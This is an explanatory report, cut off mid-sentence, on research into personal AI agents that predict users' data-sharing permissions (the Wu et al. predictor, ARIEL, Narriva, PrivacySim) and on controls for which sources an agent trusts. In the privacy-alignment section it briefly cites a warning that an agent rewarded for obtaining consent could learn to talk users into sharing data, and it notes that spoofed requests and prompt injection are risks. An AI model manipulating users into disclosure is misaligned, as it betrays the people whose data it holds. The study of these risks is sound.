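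Participants' willingness to share data depended heavily on the subject of the task. They chose "always share" for 56% of the data in entertainment tasks but 22% in finance tasks, and "never share" for 3% in entertainment and 17% in finance. Their answers also varied within a subject. In travel tasks, they chose "always share" 51% of the time when a weather tool requested the data but 18% when the request came from cloud storage, from which the assistant would fetch documents such as passport scans. An agent that learned one setting for all travel tasks would miss this variation.

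Participants also shared more when they believed a task required the data. They shared unnecessary items about 78% of the time when they thought the items were needed, and still shared them 38% of the time when they correctly saw that they weren't. The assistant's requests for unnecessary data made some participants more cautious, raising the share who never chose "always share" from 17% to 26%. Younger people and those familiar with AI tended to share more.

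Across all subjects, participants chose "always share" for 34% of the data that the tasks needed and "never share" for 11%. More than half of their answers therefore applied only to the current request, and they wanted the assistant to ask again.

### Sharing too much or too little

Over-permissioning means sharing data that a task does not need, and under-permissioning means withholding data that it does need. Of the participants, 97% over-permissioned at least once and 91% under-permissioned at least once. Over-permissioning was more common, and 90% of participants did it on at least 15% of the requests they saw. No participant handled every request appropriately, and fewer than one in five handled at least 90% of them appropriately.

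Participants were most likely to overshare items that were obscure and seemed harmless. Over-permissioning reached 89% for workspace names in programs such as Slack, and Wu and colleagues suspect that participants were unsure whether the task needed them. By contrast, participants withheld a child's name 65% of the time and passport information 54% of the time.

Calling the second kind of answer an error is debatable. The researchers decided what each task needed when they designed the tools, so a parent who would rather do without a service than reveal a child's name counts as under-permissioning. They acknowledge that many of these refusals seemed deliberate, and that a dummy name would sometimes work. Sharing too much is harder to defend as a preference because the user gets nothing in return for the data, and a program that learns to copy people's decisions will also copy this carelessness.

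### How the predictor works

Wu and colleagues built such a program, which predicts whether a user would allow or refuse a request. It combines two techniques. In-context learning has a language model work from examples in its prompt. Collaborative filtering predicts a person's choices from those of people with similar records, as shops do when they recommend products. The program works in six steps:

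1. It writes the user's earlier decisions into the prompt of o3-mini, an OpenAI model. Each entry gives the task, the piece of data, the tool that wanted it and the user's answer. The prompt also describes the user's age range, education, gender, experience with AI and views on privacy.
2. A separate program, LightGCN, builds a network that links users to the requests they have answered. It gives every user and every request a list of numbers, then repeatedly averages in the numbers of their neighbours in the network. Users who made similar decisions end up with similar lists.
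3. For a request that the user has not answered, LightGCN multiplies the user's numbers by the request's numbers and adds up the results. A high total suggests that the user would allow the request, and a low one that they would refuse.
4. The program keeps only the clearest of these predictions, which cover 35% of requests, and adds them to the prompt as further examples.
5. o3-mini reads the examples and the new request, then answers "allow" or "refuse" with a confidence score.
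6. In a finished product, a low score would escalate the decision to the user.

Suppose a pharmacy's booking tool requests Joan's insurance number. Her history shows she gave the number to a hospital but refused it to a fitness app. LightGCN finds that people with similar histories gave it to the pharmacy. o3-mini receives all three entries and will probably allow the request.

The researchers tested the predictor on 7,563 decisions by 181 participants. They split the questions into five parts, hid one part at a time and predicted its answers from the other four. They used only the "always share" and "never share" answers, which left out every case in which a participant wanted the assistant to ask again. Those cases are probably harder to predict because the participants had not settled on a lasting answer.

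The table shows how the results improved as the prompt included more of the user's own history. The last column gives the proportion of "never share" decisions where the predictor wrongly allowed the request.

| History used | Earlier queries | Accuracy | Precision | Refusals wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 66.9% | 83.0% | 30.6% |
| A quarter | 1–4 | 77.7% | 87.6% | 25.4% |
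| Half | 2–8 | 82.1% | 90.0% | 21.2% |
| Three quarters | 3–12 | 83.7% | 91.1% | 18.7% |
| All | 4–16 | 85.1% | 92.8% | 15.2% |

The first one to four queries raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, while using the full history instead of three quarters of it added only 1.4 points. A new agent could therefore learn a good deal from a short session at the start.

Without any history, the predictor was right 66.9% of the time, which is less accurate than approving every request. Participants allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests, so a program that approved everything would have been right 69.3% of the time. However, it would also have released every item that people wanted to protect.

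Borrowing from similar users through collaborative filtering added little to overall accuracy. The predictor scored 84.4% with only the user's own decisions, 83.3% with only collaborative filtering and 85.1% with both. Combining the two did help protect data, as the share of refusals wrongly overridden fell from 17.9% to 15.2%.

### What the errors would mean for Joan

Precision is the share of the predictor's approvals that the user would also have approved. At 92.8%, about seven in every hundred items the predictor released would be data the user had said never to share. In the test, that comes to roughly 350 of 4,800 items.

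This figure would drop if more of the requests were unwelcome. Suppose most requests to Joan's agent come from pushy shops, and she would refuse 80 of every 100. If the predictor still allowed 85.2% of the requests she wanted to allow and 15.2% of those she wanted to refuse, it would allow 17 requests correctly and 12 wrongly. Its precision would be only 58%, even though it was no worse at judging either kind of request.

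Wu and colleagues also report 94.4% accuracy for high-confidence predictions, but these cover only 25.9% of requests. Out of 100 requests, the predictor would decide about 26 and get one or two of them wrong. That would reduce Joan's approval fatigue somewhat, but she would still have to review the other 74.

Errors also accumulate over a task. Suppose that booking a trip takes five independent decisions, about Joan's passport, phone number, payment card, calendar and location. At 85.1% accuracy, the chance that all five are right is 0.851^5, or about 45%. At 94.4% it is about 75%, but that figure applies only to the rare task in which the predictor is confident about all five decisions. On average, it would be confident about only one or two of them.

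These chances vary widely between users. The predictor averaged 97.6% accuracy for the fifth of participants it predicted best and 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst. At those rates, it would get all five decisions right 89% of the time for a typical participant in the first group and 16% of the time for one in the second.

In practice, permissions usually depend on one another. Cui, Ding and Bi (2026), in *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, give the example of placing an order, which may require permission to fill the cart and to use the credit card. Their model estimates how likely a user is to grant a permission if they have already granted the ones it depends on, then multiplies this by the probabilities of those earlier permissions. If Joan has an 80% chance of allowing the cart, a 60% chance of allowing the card and a 90% chance of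 allowing the order once she has allowed both, the model estimates a chance of about 43% that she will allow the order (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6). Its estimate for an order is therefore never higher than its estimate for the card payment the order requires.

If the predictor's mistakes tend to fall on the same trips, more than 45% of trips will be free of mistakes. That share still can't exceed 85.1%, the accuracy of a single decision.

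### Guessing from a profile

Users could skip even a short training session if an agent could guess their limits from a profile. In *PrivacySim*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) tested this with data from 1,000 people, 200 from each of five published studies, including the one by Wu and colleagues. They gave nine language models different combinations of each person's demographics, experience with AI and stated attitudes to privacy, and asked the models to predict that person's answers to seven to ten questions about sharing data.

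Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result, 40.4%, but predicting the most common answer to each question would have scored 48.8%. On the questions from Wu and colleagues' study, Gemini scored 42.7%, and predicting the most common answer would have scored 54.0%. These scores can't be compared with the 85.1% above because the models had to choose among all four answers, including the two that applied only to the current request.

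The comparison with the most common answer is slightly unfair because the researchers calculated that answer from the responses of the participants they were testing. Still, knowing what most people said was more useful than a profile of the individual. Larger models and longer reasoning made almost no difference.

On their own, people's stated attitudes to privacy often predicted their answers less well than their experience with AI did. People with a lot of AI experience were the hardest to predict from their profiles. Flemings and Annavaram suspect that the models wrongly treated familiarity with AI as a sign of willingness to share data with it.

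A profile can work much better if it summarises past decisions. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) presents Narriva, a system in which a language model reads a person's earlier answers about privacy and writes a short description of that person. The system then checks whether the description predicts those answers, and revises it until it predicts them consistently.

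Narriva predicted new data-sharing decisions with up to 87% accuracy. Across five datasets, it beat a model given no information about the person by 6 to 17 percentage points, and its descriptions were 80% to 95% shorter than the raw answers. Joan could read such a description and correct it, which she couldn't do with LightGCN's lists of numbers. When a person's answers show no clear preference, the researchers suggest that an agent point out the inconsistency and ask a specific question.

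### Imagined sharing and real sharing

The two main studies may not predict how people share real data, because nobody in them sent any. Wu and colleagues also deliberately asked participants about their privacy concerns at the start, because this tends to make people more careful. Joan may be less careful than the participants when she approves a form between two meetings. But she may also be more hesitant to share her actual passport number than to click "share" for an imaginary assistant. It is hard to know which effect is larger.

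Researchers have long reported a gap, known as the privacy paradox, between what people say about privacy and what they do. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) describes studies in which concern about privacy only weakly predicted whether people joined a social network and how much they shared there. It also cites a growing literature that disputes the paradox.

General concern about privacy can be compatible with sharing data in a particular case. Joan may worry about companies that trade in personal data and still give a courier her number because she wants her medicine. Scenarios have an advantage over questionnaires because they specify who wants the data and what for, as contextual integrity requires.

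But even specific choices depend on which option people start with. In a gift card experiment described in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), people who held an anonymous $10 card tended to keep it when offered a trackable $12 card. Those who started with the trackable card also tended to keep it, so the starting card affected how much people seemed to value their privacy.

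*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. If tracking is the default, people have to buy privacy, and few do. If privacy is the default, they want compensation for giving it up, and few accept the amount on offer. So if an agent shares data by default and treats Joan's silence as consent, her silence would reflect the default more than her preferences.

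Giving users more control can also lead them to disclose more. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* describes another experiment, in which participants who could decide which of their survey answers would be published revealed more sensitive information. An approval screen might similarly make Joan feel safe enough to share things she would otherwise keep to herself.

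A direct test would compare people's answers to scenarios with what they later let a real agent send. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues did this. Both also collected their data in a single session, so they could not see whether people changed their minds. An agent should therefore treat answers to scenarios as provisional and give more weight to the user's real decisions as they accumulate. It should also record the date of each answer and whether the request was real.

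### When similar users are wrong about Joan

Collaborative filtering works because people often agree about which data to share. In Wu and colleagues' study, 70% of pairs of participants who saw the same requests made the same choice for at least 60% of the data types. But participants agreed mainly about data such as music and hobbies, and disagreed most about account credentials, employment details and driving licence numbers.

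The predictor's accuracy followed the same pattern. It was right every time about fitness goals and hobbies, but only 64% of the time about employment details and 59% about payment details. Its mistakes about payment details were mostly overcautious. It refused 88% of the requests that participants would have allowed, which is annoying but safe. With employment details and travel history, it released 29% of what people wanted to withhold.

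Predictions were least accurate for users with unusual preferences. o3-mini tended to follow the suggestions from collaborative filtering even when they were wrong. These suggestions were correct 99.5% of the time for the best-predicted fifth of participants, compared with 89.5% for the worst-predicted fifth. One participant shared data freely for smart-home, travel and health tasks but usually refused for social, finance and shopping tasks. The predictor was right about this person 49% of the time, no better than chance.

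Wu and colleagues expect collaborative filtering to improve with a larger and more varied group of users, because people with unusual preferences will then have closer matches. More users won't help if the reason for a limit is personal. Joan may keep her number from shops because an abusive former partner once got it from one. Other customers' choices can't reveal that, and most of them may be glad to give a shop their number for a delivery.

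The agent should therefore apply Joan's stated rules first and her past decisions second. It should use other people's decisions only when she has left no guidance and a mistake would do little harm. ARIEL is a system designed to draw more guidance from a user's past decisions by applying logical rules to them.

For the remaining cases, Wu and colleagues suggest setting a separate confidence threshold for each user or subject and excluding the types of data that people disagree about most. The agent would then stop asking Joan about her taste in music but keep asking about her bank details.

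## Applying past sharing decisions to new requests with logical rules

If Joan let a bank have her full Social Security number to open an account, her agent hardly needs to ask whether the same bank may have the last four digits for the same purpose. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Yi and colleagues, 2026) presents ARIEL (Agentic Reasoning with Individualized Entailment Logic), which is built around this kind of inference. A language model ranks factors such as data types and recipients by risk, and fixed rules then determine whether an earlier decision settles the new request. If none does, the agent escalates the request.

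The agent starts with a memory D of past requests R, each stored with the user's verdict v:

D = {(R1, v1), (R2, v2), …, (Rn, vn)}

ARIEL's memory holds past requests, each with the user's verdict of "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Each request specifies the five parameters of contextual integrity: the sender, the recipient, the person the data is about, the type of data, and the terms of sharing, which include the purpose. Given this memory and a new request, ARIEL decides whether to share the data, refuse, or ask the user.

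### How an old decision carries over

Before any new request arrives, the language model reads the user's past decisions and writes a ranked list for each parameter except the person, who is always the user. The levels in each list run from lowest to highest risk. Data is ranked from least to most sensitive, recipients from most to least trusted, and senders from most to least entitled to pass the data on. Terms are ranked from those with the strongest safeguards and most relevant purpose to those with the weakest safeguards and least relevant purpose.

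The user's own decisions take priority in these rankings. If Joan lets her parents have something that she refuses to her friends, the model must put her parents on a safer level. Where her history is silent, the model falls back on general norms, such as that people usually trust family more than acquaintances. For one person in the tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a data list with six levels:

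1. Public information that isn't personal
2. Habits and preferences that don't identify the user
3. The user's home and its security
4. Contact details and social connections
5. Sensitive personal information and location
6. Health and medical data

When a request comes in, ARIEL picks out the past requests that differ from it in at most one parameter. The model places the old and new values of that parameter on the list, and the program compares their levels:

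- An approval carries over if level(new) ≤ level(old).
- A refusal carries over if level(new) ≥ level(old).

Each past verdict that carries over to the new request counts as one vote, and the majority decides. If the vote is tied or no verdict carries over, the agent asks the user.

The table applies these rules to requests for a Social Security number, with one past decision in memory in each case. The data list puts a partial number at level 3 and a full number at level 4.

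| Past decision | New request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approved: full number to a bank, to open an account | Partial number, same bank and purpose | Share, because 3 ≤ 4 |
| Refused: partial number to a hospital, for an appointment | Full number, same hospital and purpose | Refuse, because 4 ≥ 3 |
| Approved: partial number to a bank, to open an account | Full number, same bank and purpose | Ask, because 4 is above 3 |
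| Approved: full number to a bank, to open an account | Full number to a tax official, to file taxes | Ask, because both recipient and purpose differ |

Similarly, Joan's phone rule would refuse the courier who brings her medicine, but ARIEL would ask Joan, because both the recipient and the purpose differ from those of the medical appointments she has approved. She can also trace any automatic decision back to the past request and the rule that produced it.

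The results depend on how finely the model divides its lists. On the six-level list above, a full and a partial Social Security number would probably both fall on level 5, sensitive personal information. Approving the partial number would then also let the agent share the full one, because an approval carries over between values on the same level.

The voting rule is also odd. A split vote means that the user refused a past request that the lists rank as no riskier than the new one, and approved another that they rank as no safer. Either the user was inconsistent or the lists are wrong, and counting votes doesn't show which. Flemings and colleagues mention that ARIEL could escalate these conflicts instead, which seems the better default when a mistake would disclose data.

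### Test results

The researchers tested ARIEL on older survey answers from 500 people in a smart-home survey and 302 in an education survey. In the first, people judged whether the company behind a voice assistant could pass data such as emails or bank details to a partner, a neighbour or an advertising agency. The second covered the sharing of students' data, such as a professor sending grades to parents. ARIEL received 60 of each person's judgments as its memory and had to predict ten others. The researchers left out neutral and unclear answers, which probably made the test easier.

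They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision with recall. For approvals, recall is the share of requests the user would approve that the system also approves:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

General norms predicted individual approvals poorly. On the smart-home requests, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27.1 out of 100 when it relied on its own knowledge of privacy norms, and 58.4 when the prompt listed the main norms found in the survey. It scored 79.0 when the prompt instead contained the person's 60 past decisions.

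ARIEL's best-known result is a 40.6% smaller gap to a perfect score than a competing method, measured with GPT-5 on the education requests. The competing method, which put past decisions in the prompt and let the model answer "undetermined", scored 74.4 for approvals, 25.6 points short of perfect. ARIEL scored 84.8, which is 15.2 points short. However, the score excludes requests that a method leaves undecided, and ARIEL decided only 1,603 of the 3,020 requests, while the competing method decided 2,961.

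For a fairer comparison, Flemings and colleagues also scored ordinary prompting, without the "undetermined" option, on only the requests that ARIEL decided. The table gives F1 scores for approvals.

| Survey and model | Share ARIEL decided | Prompting, all requests | Prompting, only requests ARIEL decided | ARIEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart home, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 81.8 | 87.0 | 87.2 |
| Smart home, GPT-5 | 76% | 79.0 | 85.7 | 87.4 |
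| Smart home, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 81.4 | 86.5 | 86.6 |
| Education, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 69.9 | 78.7 | 84.1 |
| Education, GPT-5 | 53% | 74.0 | 82.0 | 84.8 |
| Education, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 75.4 | 81.8 | 84.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from choosing which requests to escalate. On the smart-home requests that ARIEL decided, its rules beat ordinary prompting by less than two points, and by almost nothing with two of the three models. The gain was larger on the education requests, at two to five points.

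Knowing which requests to escalate is still valuable, because the models rarely left requests undecided. GPT-5 had that option but used it for only 59 of the education requests. On the 1,417 requests for which ARIEL found no answer, GPT-5 with past decisions in its prompt scored just 65.3, so these requests were harder.

The drawback is that users still have to decide many requests themselves. Even after the user had made 60 decisions, ARIEL escalated about a quarter of the smart-home requests and nearly half of the education requests. At those rates, if Joan's agent received thirty requests a day, she would have to answer between seven and fourteen of them.

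With 20 past decisions instead of 60, ARIEL's F1 score for smart-home approvals fell by 3.4%, compared with 8.8% for the competing method. ARIEL also decided far fewer requests, since a shorter history contains fewer close matches. A user with no history would have to answer every request.

The rules helped most with Gemma 3 4B, a Google model small enough to run on the user's own device. With this model, ARIEL raised the score for approvals from 62.5 to 75.5 on the smart-home requests and from 63.4 to 80.4 on the education requests. It decided about 74% of the smart-home requests and about 54% of the education requests.

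The researchers also examined 20 mistakes by each method. The competing method, which had to explain its reasoning first, made 14 of its mistakes by treating different things as equivalent. In one case, it assumed that a user who shared contacts with parents and close friends would also share them with housemates. Ten of ARIEL's mistakes came from a list in the wrong order, often because someone like a housemate appeared only once or twice in the user's history. Another five occurred because the model put a value on the wrong level, and the other five came from users who contradicted themselves.

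Neither survey told people that an AI agent would be deciding for them. Some of their answers might have been stricter if they had known, since Guo and colleagues found that people care more about being identified when an assistant writes the message.

### Does approving more always imply approving less?

ARIEL's rules assume that anyone who approves a riskier request would also approve a safer one. This is nearly a logical truth in the bank example, because the full number contains the partial one. In most rankings, though, the riskier data doesn't contain the safer data. The six-level list ranks medical data (level 6) as riskier than home security (level 3), but Joan's medical records reveal nothing about her burglar alarm. If she has approved sending her records to a dermatologist for a diagnosis, and the office then requests details of her home security for the same diagnosis, her approval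 carries over and the agent sends them.

That result conflicts with contextual integrity, the theory from which ARIEL takes its five parameters. Under that theory, even very sensitive medical data may go to a doctor, because sharing it with a doctor fits the medical setting.

Rules that rank people by trust have similar exceptions. Joan may let her agent tell a colleague where she will be on Saturday evening. She trusts her sister more than the colleague, so the rule also lets the agent tell her sister, even if Joan will be setting up her sister's surprise party.

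The agent can also wrongly apply a past refusal to a new request. Suppose Joan refuses to give a shop her phone number for a delivery. Her home address ranks at least as high as her phone number, whether the model classifies it as contact details or location, so the agent also withholds the address and the shop can't deliver the parcel. Joan can correct this mistake afterwards, but she can't take back the details of her alarm.

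Flemings and colleagues acknowledge that one ranking may not suit every recipient. Someone might mind a parent knowing their income more than their Social Security number, but feel the opposite about a friend. The researchers leave rankings that depend on context to later work, arguing that ARIEL predicts well without them. Its scores do suggest that a single ranking fits most of the survey requests. But if no single ranking fits a user, more data might not fix some of the ten mistakes that the researchers blame on sparse data.

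People also break the assumption for no obvious reason. One participant refused to share bank details with business and finance apps for making transactions, then approved the same request when it gave no purpose. ARIEL predicted that the participant would refuse the second request, as most people would predict.

A stricter version could extend an approval to new data only when that data is part of what the user already approved. It would handle the Social Security number correctly and ask the user about the burglar alarm. It would also ask the user more often, and ARIEL already asks a great deal.

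### Preferences in the user's own words

Joan could avoid making dozens of decisions by describing her preferences instead. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 307 smartphone users in the United States and Britain. Each user wrote a privacy statement, which typically took about eight minutes, then decided whether apps could use things like their location, contacts or microphone. Language models decided on the same requests, with and without the user's statement. The study covers 14,682 user decisions.

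The statements helped only slightly on average. With them, agreement with users rose from 66.5% to 70.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and from 67.4% to 69.9% for Mistral Medium 3. For individual users, the change ranged from a gain of 55 percentage points to a loss of 33.

The users who gained most had strong, simple views, such as one who wrote "I grant all permissions an app wants/needs." Some of those who lost most had written permissive statements but made restrictive decisions, or the reverse. Longer statements worked slightly better. Whether users filled in a form or talked to a chatbot made no clear difference overall, nor did whether the questions were about phones or about sharing in general. These results partly support Flemings and colleagues, who doubt that users can put such preferences into words at all.

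When Groschupp and colleagues added eight of a user's past decisions to the prompt alongside the statements, the model's agreement with the user fell by about one percentage point. It wrongly allowed fewer requests but wrongly refused more. Plain examples seem to have made the model more cautious without making it better at predicting the user's choices.

The study's results also suggest that a user's first answer may not be the right target. Participants reviewed 611 decisions in which GPT-4o had disagreed with them about whether to allow a request. After reading the model's explanation, they preferred its choice 49% of the time. They accepted it in 60% of the cases where they had said "allow" and the model said "deny", but in only 27% of the reverse cases. Perhaps the model noticed things they had missed, or perhaps its explanation persuaded them regardless. The researchers can't tell which,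 because participants always saw the explanation.

Wu and colleagues suggest involving the user when their predictor has low confidence, and Groschupp and colleagues also use the model's confidence to decide when to ask the user. In a cautious setting, their model needed 100% confidence to allow a request but only 50% to deny one. It decided 64% of requests and never allowed anything the user had denied, but 30% of its decisions were refusals of things the user had allowed. Refusing every request would also have prevented unwanted access, and would have matched users' decisions 56% of the time.

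This approach needs a model whose confidence reflects how likely users are to agree with its decision. GPT-4o tended to be more confident when more users agreed, but the later GPT-4.1 was nearly always confident regardless. GPT-5 did not report the probabilities needed for the calculation. ARIEL escalates when its memory contains no suitable precedent, so it works with any model that can rank things sensibly.

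A written statement could still make up for ARIEL's lack of answers on the first day. If Joan wrote that she would trust her sister with anything and her colleagues with very little, the model could use this to rank the recipients in its list. Neither study tried this combination.

### Privacy control as an alignment problem

ARIEL accounts for the risk of sharing data but hardly for what the user gains from it. In *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose that an agent learn how each user weighs that risk against the benefit. They treat privacy control as a problem of alignment, or getting an AI system to act on what a person wants. Their position paper sets out a framework and reports no experiments.

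The framework borrows from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a machine work towards the same goal but only the person knows what it is. The function R(C, a) stands for the value that the user places on action a in context C, where C consists of the five parameters of contextual integrity. A negative value means that the loss of privacy outweighs the benefit. The agent keeps a probability for each possible R, given the history H of its interactions with the user. After new feedback f, it updates them with Bayes' rule:

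P(R | H, f) ∝ P(f | R, C) × P(R | H)

The agent explains what data it would use and why, receives the user's answer, updates its probabilities, and then takes the action with the highest expected value.

In the paper's example, a user wants a restaurant for an anniversary dinner. The agent offers to search their past conversations for places they have mentioned, and the user declines. Suppose the agent had thought it 80% likely that the user would welcome the search, worth +10, and 20% likely that they would find it intrusive, worth −20, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = +4. If people answer such questions truthfully 90% of the time, the refusal raises the probability that the user finds the search intrusive to 69% and lowers the expected value to about −11. When the user later wants a quick lunch, the agent doesn't search the old conversations or ask to.

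ARIEL would probably reach the same result through different reasoning. A quick lunch is a weaker reason than an anniversary for reading private conversations, so a refusal for the anniversary also applies to the lunch.

The two designs differ more in when they ask the user. Zhang and colleagues want the agent to ask again when the context is new, or when the stakes are high and the agent is still unsure. ARIEL doesn't consider stakes, so it asks about a harmless request with no precedent but sends medical records without asking when one past approval covers them.

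Zhang and colleagues also warn that an agent rewarded for completing tasks or obtaining consent could learn to talk users into sharing data. They suggest rewarding it for describing the request accurately instead. The warning applies to ARIEL too, because if Joan approves a request after a misleading question, her approval becomes a precedent for other requests.

Explanations can leak data as well. If an agent justifies a request by mentioning someone's searches for diabetes products, it reveals a possible illness to anyone who sees the message. The record of a user's preferences is also sensitive, since a list of what Joan refuses to share, and with whom, shows what she wants to hide. The paper recommends keeping that record on the user's device. ARIEL's results with Gemma suggest that a small model on the device could apply the record to new requests.

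### Dishonest requests and changed minds

ARIEL assumes that requests are honest. If a shop claims to be a clinic confirming an appointment, its request matches Joan's approvals for medical offices and the agent sends her number. Flemings and colleagues leave this problem to other parts of the agent that authenticate requests, and note that a request's five short fields leave little room for prompt injection. But authentication only confirms who is asking, so it would not stop a real medical office from collecting numbers for an advertising list. Groschupp and colleagues also assume that apps don't try to trick the model, though they expect apps to request more data than they need.

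Joan may also change her mind, but ARIEL doesn't record when she made each decision. Suppose she approved five requests from friends' agents for her location, then refused two after a frightening experience. If all seven decisions carry over to the next request, the vote is five to two and the agent sends her location. She would have to refuse three more times before the vote tied and the agent asked her.

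After five approvals the agent stops asking, so she may not get the chance to refuse and has to notice what it is sending and correct it. The framework from Zhang and colleagues doesn't automatically solve this either. If R never changes and each answer counts as separate evidence, Bayes' rule gives the same result whichever order the answers came in. The agent would need to model how preferences change or give old answers less weight.

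Outdated approvals are a particular concern because people tend to become more careful about what they share. Participants in the *From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026) user study generally moved from sharing freely to sharing selectively, and often struggled to apply their new preferences to what they had already shared.

Some approvals are not meant to last. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for errors that develop in an agent's memory, includes cases in which an agent treats consent given once as permanent, or turns one past case into a universal rule. ARIEL guards against such overgeneralization by comparing only requests that differ in one parameter, but it can still treat one-time consent as permanent because it stores every approval without a time limit. It also cannot record, with its two verdicts, the one-time answers that were common in Wu and colleagues' study.

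Flemings and colleagues suggest that the agent could occasionally ask the user to confirm a decision it would otherwise make alone. They found no public dataset that follows people's privacy preferences over time, so they could not test this.

The memory could also record that a decision no longer applies. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes a memory system that keeps a withdrawn preference and marks it as retracted. In one test, the agent had to avoid options based on a withdrawn preference that was worded in three different ways. The retracted record let the agent recognise all three wordings, which it couldn't have done if the system had deleted the preference.

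ARIEL's rules would make it fairly easy to find the decisions to retract. When Joan refuses a request, the program can look up every earlier approval that would have applied to that request. The agent could then show her those approvals and ask whether the refusal is an exception or a new rule. If it is a new rule, the agent marks the old approvals as retracted and leaves them out of future votes.

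It would also have to rebuild the ranked lists. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* that deleting a record doesn't remove what a system has derived from it. The model may have ranked Joan's friends as highly trusted because of those five approvals. Until the model writes a new list, the agent can still send them other things because of that ranking.

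## Telling an agent which sources to trust

When someone asks for Joan's phone number, her agent can share it, refuse or check with her. Her rule to believe a consumer-testing group over shop reviews is less clear-cut, because the group is sometimes wrong and the reviewers are sometimes right. The agent needs to know how far to trust each source, and on which subjects. Google has offered a simple control of this kind in its search engine since August 2025.

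### Google's Preferred Sources

To use Preferred Sources, a user clicks an icon beside Top Stories, the block of news articles that appears for some searches, then looks up a site and ticks its box. Users can choose any number of sites, and over half of the early testers chose four or more (Osborn, 2025, *How to select your preferred sources in Top Stories in Search*). When a chosen site has fresh, relevant articles, they appear more often in Top Stories or in a separate section called "From your sources". Articles from other sites still appear. Google warns that sites without regular updates may not be available, which could rule out a reference work that changes every few years.

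In May 2026 Google extended Preferred Sources to AI Overviews, the summaries its AI writes for some searches, and to AI Mode, its conversational search. On 1 December it merged Preferred Sources with the follow button in Discover, its feed of recommended articles, and called the result Favorites. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google's new Favorites feature unifies your preferred sources across Search and Discover* that earlier choices in either place now apply in both.

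Choosing a site does less in AI answers than in Top Stories. In its documentation for site owners, which predates the new name, Google says a chosen site is "more likely to appear" in Top Stories. For AI answers, it promises only that the site's content can carry a "preferred" badge. The badge helps readers spot a trusted site among the links, but Google doesn't promise that the model will give the site's claims more weight in the answer. If Joan asks AI Mode which kettle lasts longest, her testing group's link may carry the badge while the recommendation is based on shop reviews.

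The merger also treats following a site as a sign of trusting it. Joan may follow a gossip site in Discover because it amuses her. *Google Favorites Combines Preferred Sources & Follow* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's statement that such choices "will automatically become Favorites". The gossip site can now carry a badge in her AI answers too, even though she never told Google that she believed it.

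Google's figures on the use of Preferred Sources are large but hard to interpret, because they don't show how many people use the feature. Google's *Preferred Sources in Top Stories is now available in English* (2025) reported that people had chosen nearly 90,000 different sites. Loew's *Personalize the content you see on Search, Discover, and News* (2026) put the total at more than 600,000 by August 2026. Each site counts once, whether one person or a million selected it. Keverenge reports that use grew more than sevenfold in 2026, but that doesn't give the number of users either.

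According to Google's *Preferred Sources is now available in all languages* (2026), marking a site also makes a reader twice as likely to visit it from the results. Part of the increase may occur because marked sites appear more often. Readers can also click on an article because it interests them without believing it.

### Site lists and plain instructions

AI research tools offer stricter controls. ChatGPT's deep research feature searches many pages and writes a report with citations. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, a user can list websites before the search starts, and by default the tool then reads only those sites when it searches the web. If the user chooses to "prioritize" them instead, the tool gives them more weight but also searches the rest of the web. OpenAI doesn't specify how much more weight. The user can also interrupt the research and change the sources.

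This works well for a single report, but Joan wants a standing rule. In *Add ability for users to include trusted reference websites*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a ChatGPT user asked for a permanent list of trusted websites in the settings, including medical sources such as PubMed and the Mayo Clinic. The user complained that people asking about medicine can't be sure ChatGPT is using the best information.

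Developers can limit which websites an agent reads. Anthropic's web search tool for Claude lets them supply a list of allowed domains, such as example.com, or a list of blocked ones, but not both. A program can enforce such a list just by comparing addresses. The list controls which pages the model reads, but not how much weight the model gives them.

Joan could instead write "rely on this group for product tests". That sentence names both the source and the subject, and she doesn't need to find a settings page. But the model has to work out what counts as a product test, recognise the group's findings when a newspaper repeats them, and decide what to do if the newspaper disagrees.

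### What each form of trust leaves out

These controls express trust in different ways, and each leaves something out.

| Form of trust | Joan's version | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed list | Read only the testing group's site. | How much to believe the site, or where to look if it has no answer |
| Ranking | Put the testing group first, newspapers second and shop reviews third. | How large the gaps are, or when several lower sources should outweigh a higher one |
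| Weight | Assume the testing group is right 90% of the time. | That the group knows more about kettles than about medicines, or that another source copied from it |
| Trust limited to one subject | Believe the testing group about household products. | How much to believe it, or which source to use when a claim belongs to two subjects |

Whether a kettle's plastic is bad for your health is a question about two subjects, so Joan's agent would have to split it. The testing group may know how much plastic ends up in the water, but the agent would need a medical source to learn what that plastic does to the body.

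Preferred Sources is an unranked list of sites to show more often, so users can't express any of the distinctions in the table with it. They can limit trust to one subject only if the publisher gives that subject its own domain or subdomain, such as food.example.com, because Google doesn't accept folders such as example.com/food. Rijo (2026) points out in *Google Preferred Sources gains 255,000 selections since late May* that a reader who wants a site's food section but not its politics section often has no way to choose it.

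### Working out a disagreement

Weights are the only form in the table that lets an agent calculate what to believe when sources disagree. Suppose Joan asks whether a kettle switches itself off when it boils dry. Before reading anything, her agent considers yes and no equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. The testing group, which is right 90% of the time, says yes. A shop reviewer who is right 60% of the time says no. We assume that each is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no, and that they make their mistakes independently. Then

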